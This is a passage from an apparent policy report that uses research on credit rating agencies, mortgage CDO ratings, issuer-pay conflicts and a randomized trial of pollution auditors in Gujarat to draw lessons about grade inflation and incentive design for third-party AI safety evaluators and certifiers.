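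A rater's incentive to lie can depend on its mix of business. Suppose that approving every complex product would double a rater's income from those products this year but carry a 10% risk of exposure, which would cost the rater five years of its normal income from all sources. A rater that normally earns $60 million a year from simple products and $40 million from complex ones would gain $40 million by lying and lose an expected $50 million, so it stays honest. If the two incomes were reversed, the rater would have reason to lie, because it would gain $60 million for the same expected loss, even though its total income and the risk of exposure would be unchanged.

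By this reasoning, a large audit firm with many other clients has more to lose from a false AI certificate than a firm that only evaluates frontier AI models. This holds only if the other clients would hear about the false certificate and care. The large firm might also know less about AI.

Mathis and colleagues also found that reputation can move in cycles. A rater reports accurately until investors trust it, then uses that trust to sell inflated grades, and has to rebuild its reputation once investors find out. A good record therefore does not reliably predict a certifier's next grade, since the most trusted certifier can charge the most for an inflated one. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, link the value of a reputation to wider conditions, including fee income, default rates and competition for analysts. AI evaluators face strong competition for staff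 because the developers they evaluate want to hire the same specialists.

A certifier can also build a reputation by publishing bad grades that nobody asked for. Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia (2013) show that investors can infer from an unfavorable unsolicited rating that the agency can resist the temptation to inflate. In their model, unsolicited ratings are lower than solicited ones because issuers with good prospects request a rating, not because agencies mark the others down unfairly. Under some conditions, allowing unsolicited ratings makes standards stricter overall. AI evaluators could most easily publish unsolicited grades for models already on the market.

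Cole and Cooley are less pessimistic about reputation. In their model in *Rating Agencies*, reputation ensures that ratings reflect sound assessments, even though issuers pay for them. Some distortion remains because issuers need not reveal the ratings they buy. Cole and Cooley place more of the blame on financial regulations that relied on ratings.

### When a rule uses the letter itself

Investors appear to discount inflated grades when they are free to. Kronlund found that bonds with upward-biased ratings were more likely to default, but that investors had accounted for the bias when buying them. If all users of grades did this, inflation would do much less harm.

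Laws and contracts that rely on ratings apply them at face value, even when investors discount them. If a fund's rules require bonds rated at least BBB-, its manager can buy a BBB- bond that they think deserves a BB, but not a BB+ bond that they think is underrated. The manager's opinion affects the price they will pay, but only the rating determines whether they may buy. Bolton and colleagues suggest that such rules may help create trusting investors, because a manager who must buy highly rated bonds has less reason to check whether the ratings are accurate.

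Issuers will then pay for an AAA rating even if it carries no information. Suppose investors will pay an extra $2 for the information in an honest AAA, and a rule that lets banks hold less capital against AAA bonds makes any such bond worth another $3 to them. If half of all bonds deserve AAA, an honest agency can collect up to $5 on half of them, an average of $2.50 per bond, and must pay for its research from that. An agency that rates every bond AAA can collect $3 on each and needs no research. If the rule added only $1, the honest agency would collect an average of $1.50 per bond and the dishonest one $1.

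Opp, Opp and Harris (2013), in *Rating agencies in the face of regulation*, developed this idea in a model where investors are fully rational. When the regulatory advantage of a high rating is large enough, the agency stops investigating and hands out high ratings, and investors still want the bonds even though they know this.

Rule-makers could try to adjust for inflated grades on users' behalf by raising the required grade from A to AA. But issuers would then have the same reason to seek an undeserved AA, and companies that deserved an A would no longer qualify. After the 2008 financial crisis, US regulators instead removed ratings from many of their rules.

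The same thing could happen with AI grades. If a government agency may buy only AI models with a "level 3" certificate, its purchasing officer needs the certificate whether or not it means anything. A developer whose model falls just short has a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. If the rule accepts a pass from any approved certifier, the developer may succeed even when all of them are honest. By the earlier calculation, an AI model half a standard deviation below the mark has a 67% chance of getting a pass from at least one of three honest certifiers.

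### A model of private regulators for AI

Most of this theory concerns bonds, but *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a proposal specifically for AI, called a regulatory market. Under this proposal, a government would set safety targets, and AI companies would have to hire a licensed private regulator to show that they meet them. These regulators resemble certifiers, but they could also penalize companies.

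Each private regulator first decides whether to be high-quality, which means investing in good tools and staff, or low-quality. In the main example, investing costs 1 unit and gives the regulator a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, while a low-quality regulator catches nobody. Competing AI companies see the regulator's choice and then decide how to behave. They can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when they face a high-quality regulator. Unsafe companies develop AI faster but risk a disaster, and a regulator that catches one slows it to half the speed of a safe company.

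Left alone, regulators would choose low quality because it is cheaper. A flat government payment to every regulator would not change this, since high-quality and low-quality regulators would both receive it. Bova and colleagues compare two other schemes. A "bounty" pays a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant" incentive pays every regulator, but the government takes the money back if the regulator lets an unsafe company through. The table gives regulators' profits when either payment is worth 1.2 units.

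| How AI companies behave | Bounty: high-quality regulator | Bounty: low-quality regulator | Vigilant: high-quality regulator | Vigilant: low-quality regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row explains the result. Once a regulator invests, the companies behave safely, so it catches nobody and collects no bounty, however large the bounty is. The vigilant incentive instead pays the regulator for deterring unsafe behavior, so investing is worth 0.2 and not investing is worth nothing. If a low-quality regulator never catches anyone, the payment only has to exceed the cost of investing.

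Bova and colleagues then model regulators and companies that gradually copy whichever strategies earn more and occasionally experiment. They focus on cases where companies would choose to be unsafe although society would prefer them to be safe. Under bounties, regulators in these cases learn not to invest and companies remain unsafe. Under vigilant incentives, many regulators invest, and unsafe behavior falls but does not disappear. The first row of the table shows one reason. If companies become safe out of habit, a regulator can save money by cutting quality and still collect its payment, and companies may later notice that no competent regulator is checking them.

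Vigilant incentives are harmful when the danger is small and speed is valuable, because regulators then slow down companies that society would rather leave alone. Larger payments make this worse. A government that regulated directly, with the same 60% chance of catching unsafe companies, would deter all the unsafe behavior in the cases that matter, but it would also hold back many more companies unnecessarily. The private market avoids some of this unnecessary restriction because regulators stop investing when they can neither deter nor catch unsafe companies. This advantage depends on how society weighs speed against safety. Bova and colleagues find that excessive regulation is no longer an important concern if an AI disaster would do great harm to people outside the industry.

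A reputation ranking based on how many dangerous flaws evaluators found would act as a hidden bounty. Evaluators might exaggerate their findings or lose interest in developers that had become safe. This complicates the idea that a certifier should prove its independence by publishing bad grades.

The model leaves out the central problem in the rating agency literature. It matches companies with a regulator, so they cannot shop for a lenient one, and it excludes collusion between regulators and the companies they oversee. Yet Bova and colleagues expect AI companies to pay more to regulators they think will evaluate them favorably. If a developer offered a regulator 2 units to overlook a problem, the fear of losing a payment of 1.2 units would not stop the regulator from accepting.

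Vigilant incentives also require the government to discover failures that the private regulator missed. Without an event like a bond default to expose those failures, the government would need its own skilled monitors, and a shortage of such skills is one of the main reasons for using private regulators.

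## Rating records from mortgage securities and the opacity of rating models

The collapse of mortgage securities in 2007 and 2008 gave researchers a large record for testing theories of rating inflation. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, count 36,346 structured securities that Moody's downgraded in those two years, nearly a third of them from AAA. The average downgrade was about five notches, compared with 1.8 notches for corporate bonds downgraded in the 2001–2002 recession.

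The structure of these mortgage securities made their ratings unusually sensitive to mistakes. Small errors could make the ratings badly wrong even if the agencies were completely honest, so it is hard to tell bias from bad luck.

### How risky loans became AAA securities

To turn risky loans into safe securities, a bank pools the loans and sells ranked claims on the pool, called tranches. The lowest-ranked tranche absorbs the first losses, and the highest-ranked one loses money only after all the others are exhausted.

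*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) illustrates tranching with bonds that each have a 10% chance of paying nothing and otherwise pay $1. An issuer pools two of them and sells two tranches that each promise $1. The junior tranche fails if either bond defaults, and the senior tranche fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior tranche fails 1% of the time and the junior tranche 19% of the time. With three bonds and three tranches, the top tranche fails 0.1% of the time and the middle one 2.8%. Two-thirds of the money is then in claims that are safer than the underlying bonds, although the total risk hasn't changed.

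Fitch, the third large rating agency, used historical ten-year default rates of 0.19% for AAA corporate bonds and about 10% for BB+ bonds, which are just below investment grade. By that standard, the issuer has turned three BB+ bonds into one AAA security and two others.

This works only if the bonds tend not to default together. If they always defaulted together, the top tranche would be as risky as a single bond and would fail 10% of the time. Even a much weaker link makes the top tranche considerably riskier. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a housing slump, and each bond has a 60% chance of default in a slump and about a 7.4% chance otherwise. Each bond still has a 10% chance of default overall, so an analyst who checked the bonds one at a time would not detect the link. But all three now default together 1.1% of the time, eleven times as often as before, and the top tranche should be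 rated only AA-.

Rating agencies had little practice at estimating this correlation, because they could rate one company's bonds without knowing whether other companies would default at the same time. Subprime mortgages, which go to borrowers with weak credit, also had a short history. *A Little Knowledge Is A Dangerous Thing* (Luo, Tang and Wang, 2009) used simulations to show that a wrong model and too little data could explain part of the mispricing of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs).

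AI safety assessors can make the same mistake about correlation. If a developer has three safeguards that each miss 10% of dangerous requests, an assessor who treats the failures as independent will conclude that 0.1% get past all three. If one style of disguised request tends to defeat every safeguard, the true figure could be 1%, even though the test result for each safeguard was accurate.

### How a small error ruins the top tranche

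Issuers often repeated the process by pooling the middle tranches of many CDOs and dividing them into new tranches, creating what is called a CDO-squared. CDOs made from mortgage-backed securities were effectively CDO-squareds, because those securities were already tranches. According to Moody's, the share of CDOs backed by other structured securities rose from 2.6% in 1998 to 55% in 2006.

Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond has a 5% chance of defaulting within five years and returns half its value if it does, and the correlation between defaults in the same pool is 0.2. The middle tranche of each pool absorbs losses between 6% and 12%, and the top tranche absorbs anything beyond that. A CDO-squared combines the 40 middle tranches and divides them at the same points. The table shows the rating each tranche would deserve if one input were wrong.

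| Tranche | Original inputs | Default chance 7.5% | Default chance 10% | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDO, middle | BBB- | B+ | CCC | BB- | B+ |
| CDO, top | AAA | AAA | A+ | A+ | BBB- |
| CDO-squared, middle | AAA | BBB- | Below the scale | B+ | C |
| CDO-squared, top | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA |

If the chance of default is 7.5% instead of 5%, the individual bonds drop only two notches, from BB+ to BB-, but the middle tranche of the CDO-squared drops nine, from AAA to the lowest investment grade. At 10%, that tranche loses half its expected value. Even the top tranche of the CDO-squared, which looks secure in the table, falls to B- at 12.5%.

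Actual losses followed a similar pattern. AAA mortgage securities without government backing had lost an average of 2.3% by 2013, and *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis* (NBER, 2018) reports that the subprime AAA segment did better than other segments. The ratings failed most badly on CDOs built from asset-backed securities, mostly mortgages, which repackaged the same risks a second time. Estimated losses on these CDOs were about two-thirds of the $641 billion issued.

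### When the agency overrode its own model

A committee at the rating agency could depart from the model's result when rating a CDO, and investors could not easily see when this happened. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, obtained one leading agency's data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. They compared the share of each CDO that qualified for AAA under the agency's model with the share that actually received AAA.

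According to a 2009 draft of the study, the average AAA share was 63.4% under the agency's model, but the agency granted 75.5%, or 12.1 percentage points more. The agency adjusted 84% of the CDOs upward, and by 2007 the average adjustment had reached 18.2 points. CDOs with the worst model results gained the most. In the bottom fifth, the agency raised the AAA share from 42.6% to 69.4%, while in the top fifth it added almost nothing.

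Agencies say that when their committees override a model, they consider things it leaves out, such as the experience of a CDO's manager or insurance against losses. These are good reasons, but Griffin and Tang found that they explained very little of the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments also had more downgrades later, even compared with CDOs of the same type and year, so the committees do not seem to have been adding useful information.

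The largest adjustments went to CDOs with poor model results, so the later downgrades may show only that those results were accurate, not that the agency was trying to please its clients. Either way, the agency disregarded model results that could have alerted it to the risk.

The agency also failed to apply its published limit on how often an AAA tranche could be expected to default. Before April 2007, 91.2% of its AAA-rated CDOs met only the looser AA limit. New CDOs then began to meet the AAA limit, but the agency kept using the looser one for older CDOs. Griffin and Tang found no public announcement of a change. They calculated that, after accounting for both the adjustments and the looser limit, the average AAA tranche had only the protection expected of a BBB one.

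*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) compared an agency's ratings department, which graded new CDOs, with its surveillance department, which monitored them afterward. Both used the same model, but the ratings department made more favorable assumptions, and the CDOs that got the most favorable treatment were more likely to be downgraded. Griffin and Tang ruled out several innocent explanations, including changes to the loans in the pool and long gaps between the two assessments. This is some of the best evidence that incentives mattered, because a mistake shared by the whole agency should have affected both departments.

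An AI evaluator could override a result in the same way, for example by dismissing a model's dangerous answers as a quirk of the test. Readers could judge such decisions only if the evaluator published the original result with the final grade and explained the difference.

### What a second rating tells investors

Benmelech and Dlugosz looked for rating shopping in 30,499 structured securities held by 534 CDOs. Controlling for type and year of issue, they found that securities with only one rating were about 6 percentage points more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008, as expected if issuers were shopping for ratings. Among AAA securities, the difference was 13.8 points. Securities rated only by S&P did worst overall. Industry critics had complained that S&P's model for CDOs of corporate debt assumed no correlation between companies in different industries, which would have attracted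 issuers looking for a lenient rater.

This simple kind of shopping cannot explain most of the collapse, because more than 80% of the securities had two or three ratings. In the raw data, 12.8% of securities with one rating were downgraded, compared with 21.8% of those with three. Having a single rating is associated with worse outcomes only after statistical adjustments.

Griffin and colleagues studied the CDOs themselves instead of the securities inside them. They examined 2,790 CDOs with $1.8 trillion in AAA tranches, using data to June 2010, by which time many more downgrades had occurred, and found that CDOs with two ratings did worse than those with one. The odds of a formal "event of default" were about 0.28 times as high for a CDO rated by only one of Moody's and S&P as for a CDO rated by both. Investors had expected the opposite, and demanded about 0.05 percentage points more interest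 on CDOs with one rating.

CDOs with a single rating made up only 11% of this sample and may have been unusual in other ways, so Griffin and colleagues also examined 716 CDOs for which they had both agencies' assumptions. On the same CDO, the agencies' estimates of default probability differed by an average of 30%, and their estimates of correlation by 57%. These disagreements were large enough to change the size of the AAA tranche by about a tenth. Yet in the larger sample, of the money in tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, 96.3% was in tranches that both rated AAA.

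When Moody's model allowed 10% more AAA than S&P's, S&P approved about 7% more AAA than its own model allowed. Moody's made a smaller adjustment, about 3.5%, when S&P's assumptions were more generous. An issuer could have produced this agreement honestly, without either adjustment, by making the AAA tranche small enough to satisfy the stricter agency.

Larger adjustments by S&P predicted more downgrades. The adjustments should have made its ratings more accurate if S&P had taken its rival's more favorable view as a sign that it had missed something. When the CDOs failed, the agency that had started with the harsher view of the loans also tended to downgrade the CDOs further, so the agencies had evidently still disagreed when they gave matching grades.

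A second rater may still help. *Competition in the Credit Rating Industry* (Morkoetter, Stebler and Westerfeld, 2015) studied 154,600 mortgage tranches and found signs that agencies put in more effort when several of them rated the same security. But more effort may not produce a stricter grade if each agency knows what the client wants and what its rival will accept. Matching grades from two evaluators of an AI model are much stronger evidence if each had to commit to its grade before learning the other's.

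### Lower standards and larger clients

Ratings of ordinary mortgage securities were less misleading than those of CDOs. *MBS ratings and the mortgage credit boom* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, 2010) studied securities backed by subprime and other risky mortgages from 2001 to 2007. Deals with riskier loans had a smaller share of highly rated securities, so the ratings contained information about risk. But after accounting for the risk of the loans, rating standards fell from the start of 2005 to mid-2007.

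Ashcraft and colleagues also built a simple model from information available before the securities were sold. Deals that looked risky in this model did worse than their ratings implied, as did deals with many loans whose borrowers had provided little documentation. The agencies could therefore have rated these deals more accurately without foreseeing the crash. But the ratings had the same weakness before the boom, so competition for clients during the boom can't be the whole explanation.

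Investors seem to have trusted these ratings too much. *Credit Ratings and Security Prices in the Subprime MBS Market* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2011) reports preliminary results showing that prices followed differences in ratings even when those differences did little to predict later defaults. By contrast, the corporate bond investors in Kronlund's study had discounted biased ratings.

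The size of the client also mattered. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2011) compared mortgage securities sold by large and small issuers. According to Griffin and colleagues' summary of the paper, large issuers received more favorable ratings and their securities later performed worse. Investors were at least partly aware of the extra risk. The trade publication HousingWire reports that during the boom, the yield spread, or extra interest investors demanded, was about 10% higher on large issuers' securities than on similarly rated ones from small issuers.

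Large issuers may have sold securities with hidden risks that an honest agency would also have missed. But Bolton and colleagues' model predicts this pattern for large clients. Nobody could repeat this study for the most capable AI models, because comparing large and small clients requires many of both.

### Models that fail when people respond to them

Agencies gave the banks that designed CDOs free access to their rating software. A bank could change the loans or the size of the tranches until it got the result it wanted from the software, and only then ask for a rating. Banks could thus see how the model worked much better than the investors who relied on it.

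This access also influenced which securities were created. Moody's model rewarded CDOs that held assets from several sectors, and Benmelech and Dlugosz cite industry experts who say that this led managers to buy asset-backed securities from other sectors. The resulting CDOs were heavily exposed to housing. On average, about 70% of the assets in the 534 CDOs were home-loan securities, and another 19% were tranches of other CDOs.

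*The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) shows how a model can fail even if it was accurate when statisticians built it. The paper examines subprime mortgages that lenders issued and sold to investors between 1997 and 2006. Investors saw only certain facts about each borrower, such as a credit score. As selling loans became more common, lenders had less reason to consider anything investors would not see, like whether the borrower's job was secure.

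Suppose two applicants have the same credit score, but one has a 10% chance of defaulting and the other, whose job is at risk, has a 20% chance. A lender that keeps its loans turns the second applicant away, so the historical data show a 10% default rate for that score. A lender that plans to sell the loans accepts both, and the default rate rises to 15% though the average score stays the same. Similarly, Rajan and colleagues found that a model built on earlier loans predicted too few defaults when applied to later ones, especially among borrowers for whom the unreported information mattered most.

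An AI safety benchmark can lose its predictive value in the same way once developers train for it. An evaluator that still relied on last year's evidence that the benchmark was accurate would be making an honest mistake, but developers would have caused it.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) examines banks that graded their own loans. New rules let German banks use their own models to estimate the risk of a loan, and lower estimates allowed them to hold less capital. Because banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, the researchers could compare loans under the two systems. The banks' models predicted default rates 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual ones. Yet the banks charged higher interest on loans under the new system, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier than they had told the regulator.

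That comparison reveals what the banks believed as well as what they reported. No rating agency was involved, so the study is more relevant to developers that assess their own AI models than to outside certifiers. A regulator could look for similar inconsistencies, such as a developer that reports a low risk of misuse but restricts internal access to the model or buys unusually large insurance coverage.

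### The defense that nobody saw it coming

The agencies say they made an honest mistake about house prices. S&P's president, Deven Sharma, told Congress in October 2008 that "virtually no one" had anticipated what was happening, including homeowners, banks, regulators and investors. He also said there was no evidence of misconduct by S&P's analysts. Griffin and Tang observe that an SEC examination of more than two million emails turned up only a few embarrassing ones. In the best known, an analyst who thought the model missed half of a deal's risk wrote that the deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it."

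Good evidence supports part of this defense. Simulations by Coval and colleagues show that modest errors could invalidate an AAA rating without any dishonesty. Banks also kept large amounts of these securities and lost heavily on them, so they presumably did not expect the crash. Some errors were plainly technical. Moody's admitted in 2008 that a software bug had led it to give AAA ratings to billions of dollars of securities.

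An agency can fail to predict a crash and still know that its ratings would not hold up in one. On a call in March 2007, Fitch told an investment firm that its model assumed house prices would keep rising by a few percent a year. Asked what would happen if prices instead fell by 1% to 2% a year for an extended period, Fitch said that the model would break down completely and that the damage might reach AA or AAA tranches. Even if Fitch honestly believed its forecast, it should have told every investor how much its ratings depended on that assumption.

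The defense also does not explain why an agency gave more favorable ratings than its own model supported, or why it used more favorable assumptions to rate new deals than to monitor old ones. A national fall in house prices would have hurt all these securities, but it did not influence decisions the agencies made years earlier.

Uncertainty about a model can also hide inflation. In the simulation, an agency can give AAA to a tranche that would otherwise deserve B+ by assuming a correlation of 0.2 instead of 0.4. Since Moody's and S&P often disagreed this much about the same CDO, an agency could choose the lenient figure and point to respectable experts who agreed with it. If the tranche failed, an analyst who chose 0.2 to please a client could give the same explanation as one who sincerely believed in it.

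AI evaluators have at least as much freedom as rating agencies, because they decide how long to search for dangerous behavior and which partial successes to count. Fixing these choices before they see a developer's results would make it harder to inflate grades unnoticed. They could also publish the grade that less favorable assumptions would produce. Griffin and colleagues recommend similar openness for rating agencies, including disclosure of every key assumption, every discretionary adjustment and the fees received. But publishing the full test in advance would help developers train for it, so an evaluator might disclose its rules beforehand and release the test questions only after it retires them.

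None of these studies measures how much of the collapse came from error and how much from inflation. The two probably made each other worse, since an agency under pressure had less reason to look for flaws in a model that was winning it business. Issuers paid Moody's, S&P and Fitch alike, so it is also impossible to tell from the records what would have happened if someone else had paid. Differences between the three may be evidence of catering, but a mistake they all made could have come from the way they were paid or from a view of house prices that almost everyone shared.

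## Experiments on who chooses and pays the certifier

Rating records from the housing boom cannot isolate the effect of payment, so researchers have looked for events that changed a certifier's income or its competitors but did not affect similar grades. These natural experiments are weaker evidence than a randomized trial because nobody assigned the change at random, and something else may have changed with it. Researchers have also run a randomized trial of pollution auditors in India.

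### When S&P began to charge issuers

Rating agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. This became harder in the early 1970s, when cheap photocopying let one subscriber share a rating with many others. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, note that the agencies began charging issuers around the same time. According to Jiang and colleagues, Moody's made the switch in 1970 and S&P in 1974. In between, both agencies rated the same bonds, but only Moody's charged the issuers.

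*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched from charging investors to charging issuers in 1974. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch, then rose until the difference disappeared. If companies had simply become safer, Moody's ratings should have risen too. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that gave it a greater conflict of interest, either because S&P expected larger fees or because the bonds' credit quality was lower. A general change in S&P's methods would probably have affected other bonds as well.

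The main weakness of this comparison is that it cannot show which agency was right before 1974, when S&P may have been too harsh. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that after agencies switched to charging issuers, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to those of investor-paid agencies. By this account, S&P's higher ratings were better informed, which is plausible because agencies use a company's confidential information only when the company pays for its rating. But an agency could learn more from a paying client and also be more lenient toward it, so both findings could be true.

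The timing also complicates matters. In 1975, soon after S&P started charging issuers, US regulators began to base some capital requirements for securities firms on credit ratings, which gave issuers a new reason to want high grades.

### Raters that also sold advice

Since 2010 India's securities regulator has made rating agencies disclose what share of their income from each issuer comes from services other than ratings, such as advice on managing risk. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) uses these disclosures to study 7,083 companies, 473 of which bought such services between 2010 and 2015.

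A simple comparison would greatly exaggerate the effect of these payments. Companies that bought other services had ratings about three notches higher than companies that did not, even after adjustment for industry. But safe companies buy more of these services. AAA companies in the sample bought them about 31% of the time, while companies below investment grade bought them less than 1% of the time.

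Baghai and Becker therefore compared different agencies' ratings of the same company in the same year. If two agencies rate a manufacturer that buys advice from only one of them, its true credit risk cannot explain why one rating is higher, because that risk is the same for both. On average, the agency that sold the company other services rated it 0.3 notches higher, and the difference was larger when the company paid more.

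The gap grew to about one notch among companies that had conflicting ratings and were close to an important cutoff, such as BBB-. We would expect this if companies push hardest where a better grade matters most. But some of the larger gap may be a statistical artifact, because the researchers selected companies that had just missed a cutoff according to an agency the companies did not pay for advice. This selection makes the other agency's rating more likely to be higher.

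The agency's advisory clients defaulted within a year about 1 percentage point more often than other companies with the same rating, a large difference when the average default rate was 3.8%. If their higher ratings had been correct because the agency learned something good about them while advising them, they should have defaulted no more often than those other companies.

The study cannot show exactly why this happened. The estimate of 0.3 notches comes entirely from companies that had several ratings and bought services from some raters but not others, and such companies may be unusual. A company might also choose to buy advice from an agency that already thinks well of it. Or it might use the advice to learn how to do well in the agency's rating model, so that even honest analysts could rate it too highly. The Indian agencies had separated their advisory and rating businesses, so separation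 was apparently not enough.

An AI evaluator could have the same problem if developers also paid it to help them improve their safeguards or prepare for tests. A rule fixing the evaluation fee would not affect this other income. Baghai and Becker suggest disclosing all payments between a company and its rater. The Indian agencies already disclosed some of this information during the study, but the gap in ratings existed anyway.

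### What happened when competitors arrived

Fitch's growth gave researchers a way to test the conflicting theories about competition. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its share grew much faster in some industries than in others. In construction, its average share rose from 8% in 1995–2000 to 28% in 2001–2006, while in air, water and truck transport it rose only from 12% to 15%.

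Becker and Milbourn tested whether Moody's and S&P's ratings changed more in the industries where Fitch grew more, after accounting for each industry's usual ratings and for changes that affected all industries. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, company ratings were 0.19 notches higher on average, equivalent to about one company in five moving up a notch. The estimate fell to about one company in nine when they followed the same companies over time and controlled for their finances. For individual bonds, the estimate was about one in seventeen.

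Investors could adjust to slightly higher ratings if the ratings still separated safe companies from risky ones, but the ratings seem to have done this less well too. In one calculation, in industries and years where Fitch had a low share, companies that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade. Where Fitch had a high share, they were 2.2 times as likely.

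The main weakness is that Fitch did not expand at random and might have grown fastest in industries that were improving or where default was hard to predict. Becker and Milbourn found no link between its growth and several measures of industry profits or demand for debt. Companies' accounts also predicted default just as well where Fitch had a high share, so those industries do not seem to have been unusually hard to judge. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the evidence and found no relation between Fitch's share and rating levels after controlling for unobserved industry effects.

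If the effect was real, ordinary rating shopping probably doesn't explain it. Moody's and S&P rated almost every publicly issued, taxable US corporate bond whether or not the issuer paid, so an issuer could add a Fitch rating but could not drop the other two. Becker and Milbourn think competition made a good reputation less valuable by reducing the future profits an agency could earn from it.

Competition from a rating agency that charges investors seems to have had the opposite effect. *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?* (Xia, 2014) compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, began covering it. S&P's ratings became more responsive to changes in credit risk, and its rating changes carried more information. The market also reacted more strongly to those changes, according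 to a summary from the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts. Chinese issuer-paid agencies also became less generous when an investor-paid agency covered the same companies.

Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, which weakens Xia's comparison. It may have started covering companies just as investors became worried about them, when S&P had its own reasons to look more closely. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* reports that managers voluntarily disclosed more bad news once Egan-Jones covered their company. S&P could also have used this news to improve its ratings without responding to competition from Egan-Jones.

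Investors might still benefit from the new agency in either case, even if its ratings were no better than S&P's. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, found that S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's were less strict than Egan-Jones's and no more accurate. Since S&P and Fitch both charge issuers, something besides who pays must explain much of the difference between agencies.

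### A randomized trial with pollution auditors

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when auditors stop depending on the companies they audit, using an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required certain highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three different seasons, measure pollution, and report to the plant and the state's pollution board. In theory, auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

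Almost nobody trusted the audit system. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), and plants in the control group reported paying 24,000 on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000. The researchers concluded that auditors often skipped some of the measurements. The pollution board considered the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement and did little more than formally review them.

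The trial included 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers assigned 233 of them at random to a reformed system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers chose an auditor for each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of an audit and leave a modest profit.
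- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these "backchecks" but not when or where they would happen.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves. In proposals for pooled funding of AI evaluations, developers would usually contribute the money.

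Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits, or backchecks, to some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for particulates (air pollution such as soot and dust), but the backchecks found that 59% exceeded it. The table shows how many readings fell just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it.

| System | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Backcheck readings just below the limit |
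|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed | 39% | 14% |

The backchecks found far less of this bunching, which suggests that it did not reflect real improvement. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, which hiding pollution would not explain. Some auditors probably wrote down a safe-looking number without measuring anything. Plants knew when auditors were coming and could have run their filters that day, but this would not explain why auditors reported so few very low readings.

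Across all the pollutants studied, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform reduced this share by 23 percentage points, or roughly 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at plants in the reformed one, so the improvement was not due to better auditors joining the reformed system. Some false reporting remained, as the second row of the table suggests.

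The plants in the reformed system then reduced their pollution. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the control group's. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the reduction in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the control group account for part of the average effect, which falls to 0.11 standard deviations when the highest 1% of readings are capped.

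More honest audits did not significantly increase the share of readings within the legal limit. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, probably because the pollution board rarely imposed its harshest penalties on anyone else. The board threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when its own inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when they found pollution above ten times the limit. An accurate AI grade might similarly have little effect on developers if customers and regulators ignored all but the worst results.

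### Why the trial does not isolate payment

The reform changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how much they paid, and whether anyone checked the work. The trial was too small to test these changes separately, so it cannot show how much changing only the source of payment would have helped.

Duflo and colleagues think the parts of the reform depended on each other. If a central fund had paid the auditors but plants had still chosen them, plants could have kept choosing lenient ones. Random assignment alone would not have helped much if the fee had been too low to pay for real measurements. Without backchecks, auditors could have kept the higher fee and gone on inventing numbers, or taken a secret payment from the plant.

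Some evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped. Reported pollution at plants in the reformed system had been falling during the first year, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system when accuracy pay began. Backchecks may also have had a separate effect, since auditors under the old system became more accurate after the colleges had recently rechecked one of their plants. But the researchers did not randomize either comparison, so both are less reliable than the main result.

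A government that wanted to copy the trial for AI would therefore need to copy more than the central fund. The trial provides little evidence about a fund that lets developers choose their evaluators.

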